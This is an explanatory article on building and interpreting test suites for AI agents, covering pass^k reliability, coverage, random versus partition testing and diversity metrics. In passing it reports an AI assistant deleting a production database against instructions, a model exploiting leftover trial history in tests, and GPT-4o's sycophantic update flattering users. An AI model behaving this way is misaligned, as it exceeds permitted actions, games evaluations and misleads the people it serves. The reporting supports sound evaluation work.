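# Test sets for AI agents: which cases to include, how many are needed, and what a pass does not show

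## What an agent test suite is and what it means to pass one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions. The model calls tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, reads the results and decides on the next step, often many times before it finishes. Developers mostly judge agents the way they judge other software. They write a fixed collection of test situations, called a test suite, run the agent on them and count the passes. A test suite is also commonly called an "eval" or a "benchmark". People use these terms loosely, so NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an intergovernmental network on AI testing, has a footnote to clarify them.

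### The parts of a test

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. One test might start with a made-up customer whose kettle arrived nine days ago, a database that holds the order, and a written refund policy. The customer asks for a refund. The agent succeeds if the database ends up with exactly one refund, for the right amount, on that order. A case is a starting situation together with its success criterion (many authors write "task" or "test item"), and a trial is one attempt by the agent at a case.

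After a trial, evaluators can look at the transcript, which records every message, tool call and result, and at the final state of the environment, which here means the contents of the shop's database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

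A grader, which can be code, another language model or a person, decides whether the trial passed. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and runs its steps. Any score applies to the model and harness together, because the same model in a different harness is a different agent. A suite is a set of cases that people run and report as a unit.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a suite close to the shop's situation. Its retail part has 115 cases and a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent passes a case only if the final database matches the one correct end state and its replies contain the facts the customer needed. By design, the grader doesn't check how the agent got there, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer never thought of.

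Yao and colleagues concede that under this way of grading, a trial can pass even though the agent issued a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the shop's policy requires. So even for a single trial, "pass" means only that the grader accepted the result. Graders can also reject correct results. Anthropic describes how its model Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench until a researcher noticed, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95 percent. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited a suite of 102 scientific cases that experts had already reviewed several times. They found 12 defects, and the suite's creators confirmed all of them. In one, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used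 another. Wrong passes are less likely to be noticed than wrong failures, because people investigate low scores.

### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

A chatbot test can consist of one question, one answer and a check of the answer. An agent takes many steps, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. If each of 20 steps had an independent 1 percent chance of ruining the job, about 18 percent of runs would fail. This estimate is crude, since a good agent notices and repairs some of its own mistakes, but it shows why checking individual replies is a poor guide to whether the whole job gets done.

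Agents also make lasting changes to the systems they work in. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's production database despite instructions that forbade it. A plain success rate counts this as one failure, the same as a badly formatted reply. Because an agent's changes persist, testers must also restore the environment before every trial. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials.

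The same agent can pass a case in one run and fail it in the next with no change to the system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in ordinary software. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software problems. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero did not remove the spread. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small early differences grew into different strategies. A two-point gain measured with one run per case may therefore be due to chance.

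### Three jobs for a suite

People run suites for different reasons, and "it passed" changes its meaning with the reason.

One purpose of a test suite is to estimate how often the agent succeeds. The cases are a sample of a larger population of situations, as the people in an opinion poll are a sample of the electorate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two success rates: accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the suite, and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The two need different calculations, and the wider rate is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Passing means that the success rate clears a chosen threshold, and a careful tester states which of the two rates was used.

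A suite can also be used to find failures. The tester gives the agent difficult cases, such as confusing requests, hostile customers and tools that break halfway through. These cases are deliberately unrepresentative of ordinary traffic, so the pass rate does not estimate how well the agent performs in daily use, and the failures are the useful result. (NAAIMES treats red-teaming, the adversarial version of this search, as separate from capability testing and leaves it out of its guide.) If the agent passes every case, there may have been little to find or the tester may have looked in the wrong places, and it is impossible to tell which from the score.

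The remaining job of a test suite is to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen suite of core workflows and previously observed failures, rerun whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. A pass means that the agent does no worse than before on these cases.

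Regressions are harder to establish in agents than in ordinary software, where a single failed test is enough to signal one, because one failed agent run may be noise. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) therefore defines a regression as a drop of more than a chosen margin in the probability of passing, and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few trials to tell. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to judge regressions by slices, or groups of related cases, on the grounds that single cases are too noisy and the overall score is too coarse.

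A test suite can miss a drop in an agent's quality. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, to make it less wordy. Combined with other changes to the prompt, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and the company withdrew it four days later. It was one of three faults behind a run of user complaints that the company could not at first reproduce through internal use or its test suites. The suite was too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

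Developers often divide their suites into capability suites and regression suites. Anthropic advises filling a capability suite with cases the agent still struggles with, so that the pass rate starts low and has room to improve. A regression suite should have a pass rate near 100 percent. Once the agent reliably passes a capability case, that case can "graduate" into the regression suite.

Neither a capability score nor a regression score estimates how often an agent will succeed in real use, because the developer picked the capability cases for being hard and kept the regression cases because the agent already passed them. Since the agent passed nearly all the regression cases at the start, a perfect score after a change to the prompt suggests that the change did not break them. It is weak evidence about how the agent will handle a customer request unlike any in the suite.

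### One success or every success

Since runs vary, saying that an agent "can do" a case can mean two things, each with its own measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k is older and comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out one good attempt among many bad ones. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer service agent can't make many attempts at a customer's request and keep only the one that works.

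Suppose an agent has a 75 percent chance of passing a case on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it fails three trials in a row is 0.25³, or about 1.6 percent, so the probability that it passes at least one of them (pass@3) is about 98 percent. The probability that it passes all three (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42 percent.

For a whole suite, the calculation has to be done for each case and the results then averaged. An agent that always passes three quarters of its cases and always fails the rest also averages 75 percent, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75 percent. Rabanser and colleagues criticize success rates in general because an agent that fails predictably on particular cases can have the same score as one that fails at random. The predictable agent is much easier to manage, since its owner can route the cases it fails to a person.

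Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business cases, including retail refunds, and graded the final database. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50 percent of its trials and passed 47.53 percent of the cases all 20 times. If it had the same 66.5 percent chance of passing every case, it would have passed almost none of them all 20 times, so its successes must be concentrated in cases it gets right nearly every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, passed 51.70 percent of trials. It solved 89.35 percent of the cases at least once but only 10.93 percent every time, so the first figure alone would give a badly wrong picture of its reliability.

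To estimate these measures, testers run each case n times, count the c successes and calculate the share of all possible groups of k trials that meet the measure's criterion. With 6 passes in 8 trials, there are 56 possible groups of three. All three trials passed in 20 of those groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36 percent. Every group includes at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100 percent. The method assumes that the trials are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this requires earlier attempts to leave nothing behind for later ones.

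Which measure matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. A programmer who can reject bad drafts may be content with a high pass@k, but a customer who asks for a refund gets only one trial. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works alone. Some public rankings have moved to the stricter measure, including CAR-bench, which credits a case only if the agent solves it in all three trials.

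### The shop's 40 passes

The invented shop writes a suite of 40 cases. In 32 of them, a polite customer asks for a refund that the policy allows. Four are order look-ups and two are address changes. In the remaining two, the customer asks for a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and the agent should refuse. The shop runs each case once, and the agent passes all 40.

This is a respectable start by common standards. The suite's size is within the 20 to 50 cases that Anthropic suggests for a first suite, and it includes cases where the agent should refuse as well as cases where it should pay. The result gives an estimated success rate of 100 percent. The suite also found no failures, and this run is now the baseline for regression testing.

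With one trial per case, the shop cannot tell a request that the agent handles every time from one that it handles three times in four, because the second would usually pass too. The standard formula for the margin of error does not help, because it gives zero when every trial passes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that such a result does not establish that the true probability of success is one. The owner therefore has to decide whether to connect the agent to real customers and real money without knowing how reliably it handles each request.

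## Why a suite can find only the failures its cases can trigger

An agent can have many failure modes, which are distinct ways of going wrong, each with its own cause. Paying a refund that the policy forbids is one, and acting on the wrong customer's record is another. For any given failure mode, each case in a suite has some probability of setting it off. Call this probability p₁ for the first case, p₂ for the second and so on. If the developer runs each case once, the first case misses the fault with probability 1 − p₁. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n cases miss it is the product of the separate probabilities. The probability that the suite reveals the fault at least once is therefore

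1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A case that cannot trigger a fault adds nothing to the suite's chance of detecting it. If no case can trigger the fault, that chance is zero, however large the suite.

Suppose that the invented shop's agent, which passed all 40 of its cases, has two faults that the owner doesn't know about. It gives in and pays on 20 percent of the refund requests that the policy doesn't allow. It also confuses customers who have the same name, and may send one customer's refund to the other. Only the two out-of-policy requests among the 40 cases could trigger the first fault, so the suite had a 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent chance of revealing it. The suite could not reveal the second fault, because none of its made-up databases contains two customers with the same name.

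With 14 out-of-policy cases instead of two, the suite would have about a 95 percent chance of catching the first fault. If the shop doubled its suite with 40 more cases with polite customers and valid claims, the chance would stay at its current 36 percent.

Whether running the same cases again helps depends on what causes the 20 percent failure rate. If the agent gives in at random one time in five, whatever the customer writes, five trials of each of the two out-of-policy cases give ten independent chances to see the fault, and the probability of catching it rises to 89 percent. But the agent might instead always give in to customers who mention a bereavement, and only to them, with a fifth of out-of-policy requests mentioning one. If neither of the shop's two cases does, the agent will pass them every time, and only new cases can reveal the fault.

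A failure also counts only if the grader detects it. If the grader checks only the final database, p is zero for any mistake that leaves no trace there, such as the skipped confirmations in τ-bench. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate similarly depends on the scoring rule. A grader that also flags borderline answers raises the rate without any change to the model.

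### The test distribution and the deployment distribution

The test distribution is the mix of situations that testers draw their cases from. The deployment distribution is the mix that the agent meets in real use, including attacks. In the shop's suite, 5 percent of cases are out-of-policy requests. Suppose these make up 30 percent of the requests the agent gets from real customers, because people with simple claims use a web form instead. The refund fault then makes the same agent fail in 1 percent of the suite's trials but 6 percent of real conversations, only because the mix differs.

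Kaur's thought experiment describes an extreme case. An agent does harm in only one kind of situation, which is extremely rare in the test distribution but makes up nearly all of real use. A clean test result puts an upper bound on how often the agent does harm on the test distribution, but not on how often it does harm in use. With invented numbers, if the dangerous situation made up one in 1,000 test draws and 90 percent of real conversations, a suite of 40 random test draws would come back clean about 96 percent of the time, even though the agent would do harm in nine out of ten real conversations.

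To conclude anything about real use, the tester therefore needs what Kaur calls a linking assumption, a reason to believe that the situations that cause trouble in real use also appear often enough in the test. Testers rarely state this assumption. It is reasonable if they drew the cases at random from last month's customer conversations and little has changed since, but much weaker if a developer made up the cases.

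Kaur also measured how far two well-known suites are from ordinary use. AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400) contain harmful requests, which testers use to see whether a model refuses. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One comparison used the words in each prompt, giving more weight to rarer words, and the other used a neural network's numerical representation of the prompt's meaning. The suites' prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. On separate measures of distance, the two suites were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that even together they cannot stand in for real use.

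Lists of harmful requests can be expected to differ from everyday questions. Kaur notes that the real queries in the comparison come from ordinary use, while deployment also includes deliberate attacks. A suite of attacks may therefore be unlike ordinary traffic but close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing suites. Similarity of wording is also only a rough guide to what matters in the detection formula, because two requests with quite different words can trigger the same fault, and two nearly identical ones can differ in the one detail that triggers it.

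### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

Even a test on real traffic can miss a failure if none of its results count as that failure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

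OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company runs before such a launch. Its automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic.

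None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy yet, although OpenAI had known of the risk for some time. It had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and explicitly discouraged the behavior in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. OpenAI said its automated evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior".

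The A/B test's failure to catch the sycophancy is more instructive, because the test drew its situations from real use but lacked a suitable grader. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and people often like being agreed with. Training for this update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new signal, so the test partly measured what training had pushed the model to increase. The model could have been sycophantic in every conversation without lowering the score.

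Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good scores and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let qualitative concerns block a launch. Its account includes no figures for the automated evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether the suite needed new cases because the old ones never triggered the behavior, or new graders because the old ones let it through.

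### Estimating a rate and finding failures

Drawing all the cases from real use is the right way to estimate how often the agent fails, but it is a poor way to find rare failures.

Software engineers have long separated the two aims. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call them operational testing and debug testing. An operational tester draws inputs with the same probabilities as in real use and waits for failures, while a debug tester picks the inputs that seem most likely to cause them.

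The table compares different mixes of 40 cases for the invented shop. The figures are for an agent whose only fault is the refund fault, with 30 percent of real requests out of policy. Under these assumptions, the true failure rate in use is 6 percent.

| Mix of the 40 cases | Out-of-policy cases | Chance of revealing the fault | Expected failure rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own suite | 2 | 36% | 1% |
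| Random draw from real requests | 12 on average | 92% | 6% |
| Fixed shares that match real requests | 12 | 93% | 6% |
| Half the cases out of policy | 20 | 99% | 10% |

The last mix is the best at finding the fault, but its failure rate is higher than the true rate. The shop's own suite is poor at both finding the fault and estimating the failure rate. An owner can correct the last mix's rate only by knowing the real share of each kind of request and weighting the results to match. Here, 30 percent of requests times a 20 percent failure rate gives the true rate of 6 percent.

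The difference is much larger for rare situations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves two customers with the same name, and the agent confuses them half the time. Forty conversations drawn from real traffic would have about a 0.2 percent chance of revealing the fault. A single case written to test for it would have a 50 percent chance. Frankl and colleagues give the general rule for a single fault. If both methods run the same number of tests, debug testing does better whenever a debug test is more likely to trigger the fault than a real input is.

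They also explain how debug testing can waste effort. A tester who is good at thinking of strange inputs may find and repair a dozen faults that customers would almost never meet, while a fault that affects customers every day remains. Their analysis measures a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, but they acknowledge that the consequences of failures vary greatly. For an agent that handles money or private data, a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations may still be worth its own test case.

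### Fourteen ways to choose cases

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured this conflict on ten public agent suites of 45 to 607 cases, covering work such as software repair, web browsing and airline customer service. For each suite, they collected the published results of between 12 and 101 agents. They then asked what a developer would have learned by running only 10, 20 or 50 percent of the cases, and compared 14 strategies for choosing those cases without using any agent's results.

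One strategy was random sampling. Seven came from traditional software testing and used visible features of the cases, such as their length or wording. One of these, category partition, was originally a way to write test cases. Here it sorts existing cases into categories by features such as their software project, their length and whether they include an error trace, then takes one case from each category in turn. The other six strategies were designed to pick the hardest cases. In the most elaborate, a language model scored every case from 1 to 4 on five kinds of difficulty, without seeing the answers or any agent's results.

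The researchers scored each strategy on how closely the success rate on the chosen cases matched the rate on the full suite, and on how many failures those cases exposed. At the 20 percent budget, category partition gave the most accurate estimates on five of the ten suites. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, category partition's typical error was 1.8 percentage points, against 3.3 for random sampling. For one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, running 100 cases instead of 500 cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the full result.

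The model-judged strategy was much better at exposing failures. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent failed 53.0 percent of the cases it chose, compared with 27.4 percent of randomly chosen ones. The strategy found the most failures, or tied for the most, on six of the ten suites, and it beat random sampling on all ten. But choosing so many failing cases made it underestimate the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 25.8 points, because the typical agent fails only 27.2 percent of the full suite.

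The researchers also tested an outside strategy for comparison. It needs other agents' past results, because it picks cases that about half of those agents pass. Such cases are good for ranking agents. The strategy did worse than random sampling at estimating success rates on eight of the ten suites, and at finding failures on eight of the ten. A suite meant for ranking agents needs a different mix of cases from one meant for either of those purposes.

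The case for model-judged difficulty looks solid. The researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-4o mini as the judge and found a similar overall pattern. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, before several of the suites appeared, so this result makes it less likely that the main judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had simply memorized the cases.

The evidence for category partition is weaker. On USACO, a suite of programming-contest problems, its typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling, and it also did worse than random on two other suites. Its advantage across 298 pairs of agent and suite was statistically significant, but the pairs aren't independent. The strategy always picks the same cases from a given suite, so a lucky or unlucky selection affects every agent tested on it. It made only ten selections in total, and two of the suites overlap.

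Some of this unevenness is expected, because the strategy's first round treats a category with one case the same as a category with dozens. This method divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories. Thirty contain a single case, and the five largest hold 35.4 percent of the suite. The chosen cases therefore don't keep the suite's proportions, and the estimate is accurate only if the over-represented categories happen to be about as hard as the rest. Failure rates can differ a lot between categories. Among cases from the Django web framework with no error trace or exception name, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of the 59 shortest and 7 of the 14 longest.

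All 14 strategies choose from existing cases, so if no case in the full suite can trigger a fault, no subset can either. "Accurate" here means close to the score on the full suite, and the study doesn't address how closely the full suite matches real use. The failure counts also don't separate failure modes, so 53 failures could have 53 causes or only a few.

### The older debate about random testing

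Software engineers disagreed over the same question decades before anyone tested agents. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups that the program should handle alike and tries some from each. In random testing, the tester draws from all the inputs without regard to groups. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method of designing tests, and the other recommended it for the final testing of a program.

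Duran and Ntafos (1984) surprised the field by concluding, in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, that random testing may often be more cost-effective than partition testing. In their simulations, partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure. About 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 groups, and random testing doesn't require anyone to work out the groups.

In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) suspected that the simulations had been unfair to partition testing. They reran them with more groups, fewer groups, different failure rates and groups whose members behaved more alike. Partition testing came out ahead every time, but random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective. Partition testing had a clear advantage only after they changed the model so that some groups were both rare in use and prone to failure.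 In their view, the whole benefit comes from testing more heavily where failures are likely, and dividing up the inputs just for tidy coverage gains little.

Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to the parts of a program that are likely to be bad. These include code by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failures, and code its author is uneasy about. The model-judged strategy of Asgari and colleagues works on the same principle, but a language model judges what is suspect. Hamlet and Taylor also warned against using such tests as evidence that a program is ready for release. Once the programmers have fixed the faults the tests exposed, passing them again is little evidence that the program will work in ordinary use.

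In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used mathematical analysis instead of simulation to work out which conditions help or hurt partition testing. Partition testing does well when the failures are concentrated, so that at least one group fails often. It can do far worse than random testing when the failures lie in groups that the tester samples too little. The invented shop divided customer requests into sensible groups but gave only two of its 40 cases to the group with the fault. Its suite had a 36 percent chance of exposing the fault, while 40 requests picked at random from real traffic would have had a 92 percent chance.

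Partition testing is never less likely than random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, if each group's share of the tests equals its share of all inputs. Chen and colleagues report a proof that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. The gain is usually small. In the shop's table, matching shares raise the chance of detection from 92 to 93 percent. In an experiment on published programs with planted errors, a refined version of the method beat random testing by about 7.5 percent on average. Chen and colleagues recommend matching shares for testers who know nothing about where the failures are. They don't call it the best method in general, because a tester with good guesses about where the failures are can do better.

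Researchers disagreed about the practical lesson of the mathematics. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, defended partition testing as useful and argued that some of the earlier negative conclusions were wrong. Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, later considered how long each test takes. They compared random testing with a perfect systematic method that never tests the same kind of behavior twice. Suppose a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to check 90 percent of a program's inputs. The perfect method is slower on average if each of its tests takes more than 41 milliseconds, because random testing runs many more tests in the same time.

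This argument for random testing is weaker for agents, because running a case costs much more than choosing it. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, judging the difficulty of all 500 SWE-bench Verified cases cost about $8, and running the 100 cases selected from those scores cost about $80. The judging has to be done only once, however many agents are tested. Random cases also take more work to prepare for an agent than for an ordinary program. A computer can generate millions of random numbers to feed into a program, although Hamlet and Taylor already saw that testing on this scale is impractical without an automatic way to check the answers. For the shop, someone has to rebuild the database behind even a randomly chosen customer conversation, and decide what the agent should have done, before the conversation can be used as a case.

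## What makes a set of cases diverse, and how diversity is measured

A second case adds something to a suite if it can trigger a fault that the first one can't, or the same fault under different conditions. Many differences between cases do neither. Calling a suite "diverse" therefore means little until someone specifies what varies, an omission that Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Cases for the invented shop could vary in at least six ways:

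| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "I would like my money back" or "refund pls" |
| User and intent | A buyer who wants a refund, or a fraudster who wants someone else's |
| Tools and environment | A refund tool that works, or one that times out |
| Order of steps | The customer changes the address before asking for a refund, or after |
| Point at which things go wrong | The agent finds the wrong order, or finds the right one and refunds the wrong amount |
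| Underlying failure mode | The agent accepts the first of several matches, or relies on outdated information |

A tester can directly set the wording, the user, the environment and the order of steps. It is harder to control where and why the agent fails, because the tester has to predict a failure or wait for one.

Two cases can look different and still test the same weakness. In one case, a polite customer called Anna Schmidt wants her parcel sent to a new address, and the database holds two customers with that name. In the other, a terse customer wants a refund for "the mug", and the account shows two mug orders. The cases share few words and need different tools, but an agent that always takes the first search result will fail both. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, describe the same weakness in an email agent. The user asks it to forward confidential accounts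 to the "billing head", the contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent picks whichever comes first.

Two cases can also look identical and test different weaknesses. Suppose the customer writes "Please refund order 5512" in both. In one case, the return deadline has passed, and the agent should refuse. In the other, the refund is allowed, but the refund tool pays the customer and then times out before it confirms the payment. An agent that applies the refund policy perfectly may still try again and pay the customer twice.

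Chen, Yan and colleagues sort failures by how the fault enters and where it occurs. The five ways a fault can enter are ambiguity, stale information, a missing piece of information or action, the wrong item from the right source, and misplaced trust in outside input. The fault can occur when the agent retrieves information, fills in a tool's parameters, chooses an action or checks the result. The address and mug cases both involve ambiguity in choosing an action, while the double refund comes from a missing check.

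*LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) found that when language models wrote the test cases, changing the prompt added more variety than changing the model. The study compared the failure modes that different test sets triggered in two conventional web applications. It measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of failure modes in both sets divided by the number in either. With one tightly structured prompt, the similarity between models was 1.00, as every model's tests triggered the same two failure modes in one application and the same seven in the other. In the second application, sets from different prompts had an average similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.36 for sets from different models.

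### Counting filled categories

The simplest measure of diversity is a table of categories. Coverage is the number of cells with at least one case, divided by the total number of cells. The shop's 40 cases include allowed refunds, forbidden refunds, order look-ups and address changes, so a table with those four categories has 100 percent coverage. If the tester splits each category by whether another customer has the same name, the table has eight cells and coverage drops to 50 percent, even though the cases are the same. The table doesn't show categories that nobody thought of, and a filled cell may hold too few cases to reveal an intermittent fault.

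According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, no widely accepted standard defines what an agent test suite should cover, and practitioners rely on judgments specific to each project. Some proposals count parts of the system instead of kinds of request. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a system of several agents as a graph and counts the agents, permitted tool connections, forbidden tool connections and hand-offs between agents that the tests exercise. A system can finish its tasks without using many of these connections, so a high success rate does not show that the tests covered them.

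Bhardwaj combines five coverage ratios, including one for tools and one for the language models the agent is supposed to support, by taking their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product). A suite with full coverage on four ratios and none on the fifth would score 80 percent with an ordinary average but zero with the geometric mean. That is a sensible penalty for a complete gap, but it applies only to what the five ratios measure. The shop's agent confuses customers while using a permitted tool normally, so a count of tools would not reveal that the suite is missing this situation.

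### Covering every pair

Some faults need two conditions at once, such as an angry customer and a tool that times out. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Four factors with three values each already give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. But nine cases are enough to include every pair of values at least once:

| Case | Request | Customer | Records under that name | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
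| 1 | Allowed refund | Polite | One customer | Work normally |
| 2 | Allowed refund | Angry | Two customers | Time out |
| 3 | Allowed refund | Vague | One customer, two accounts | Return old data |
| 4 | Forbidden refund | Polite | Two customers | Return old data |
| 5 | Forbidden refund | Angry | One customer, two accounts | Work normally |
| 6 | Forbidden refund | Vague | One customer | Time out |
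| 7 | Address change | Polite | One customer, two accounts | Time out |
| 8 | Address change | Angry | One customer | Return old data |
| 9 | Address change | Vague | Two customers | Work normally |

The four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each case covers six of them, so the minimum is nine cases. A table of cases that covers them all is called a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes it as the most common kind of suite in this field.

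These nine cases would be more likely than the shop's original 40 to reveal the two faults it doesn't know about. In three of them, two customers have the same name. If the agent confuses such customers half the time, these cases have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of revealing the fault, compared with zero for the original suite. Three forbidden refunds give a 49 percent chance of revealing that the agent sometimes pays them, up from 36 percent.

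If there are k factors with v values each, there are k(k − 1)/2 × v² pairs of values to cover. Each case covers k(k − 1)/2 of them, so the suite needs at least v² cases. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives a larger example, with 20 factors of ten values each. There are 10²⁰ combinations, but covering all pairs takes at least 100 cases, and one software tool does it with 180.

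The method assumes that most faults depend on only a few conditions, and Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence for this from conventional software. Testing all pairs could have detected 97 percent of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls that were detailed enough to analyze. One or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures in early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. This takes far more cases, with at least 10,000 needed for four-way coverage of Kuhn's example. The nine shop cases include only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations, so they would miss most faults that need three conditions.

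The closest parallel to an AI agent in this evidence is NASA's Remote Agent, an expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help. Testing all pairs found over 80 percent of two classes of bugs in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and most conversations with an agent are such sequences. In a minimal table like the shop's, each pair of values appears only once, which is not enough to catch an intermittent fault reliably.

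The guarantee that "all pairs are covered" also depends on the choice of factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) shows for models that answer questions about images. Suppose there are 12 ways to alter the image and 12 ways to alter the question. If these are the two factors, covering all pairs takes 144 cases. If the tester splits each set of 12 into four types of alteration at three strengths, and treats type and strength as separate factors, there are four factors and 16 cases are enough. These 16 cases cover each type of image alteration with each type of question alteration, but not at every combination of strengths.

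### Distances between texts

A tester who has no list of categories can compare the cases with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The most common measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of texts. This measure becomes less sensitive as variety grows. Suppose the cases form groups of equal size, with texts identical within each group (distance 0) and completely different between groups (distance 1). The average distance is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

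Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles whenever the number of such groups doubles. The tester chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical cases and 0 for completely different ones, then fills an n × n matrix K with the similarities of all pairs. (The function must also meet a technical condition that keeps the eigenvalues below from being negative.) The matrix K/n has n eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ, which add up to 1 and describe how the variation is spread over independent directions. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

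exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all cases are identical and n if no two have anything in common, so it can be read as an effective number of different cases. If the cases fall into completely separate groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares. If the shop's four kinds of request are treated as such groups, the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 and the score is 2.0, so the 40 cases are about as diverse as two completely different ones. Ten cases of each kind would score 4.0.

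If the shop adds 40 more cases with polite customers and valid claims, the score falls to 1.5, although the larger suite can still find everything the smaller one could. A lower score therefore doesn't mean a suite detects less. The score also isn't the effective sample size, which depends on how strongly the agent's results on different cases are related.

The Vendi score also reflects whether features vary independently. Suppose two cases have a similarity of 1 if they share both tone and request, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. If half the cases are polite look-ups and half are angry refund requests, the average dissimilarity is 0.5 and the Vendi score is 2. If all four combinations of tone and request are equally common, the average dissimilarity is still 0.5, but the Vendi score rises to 2.8.

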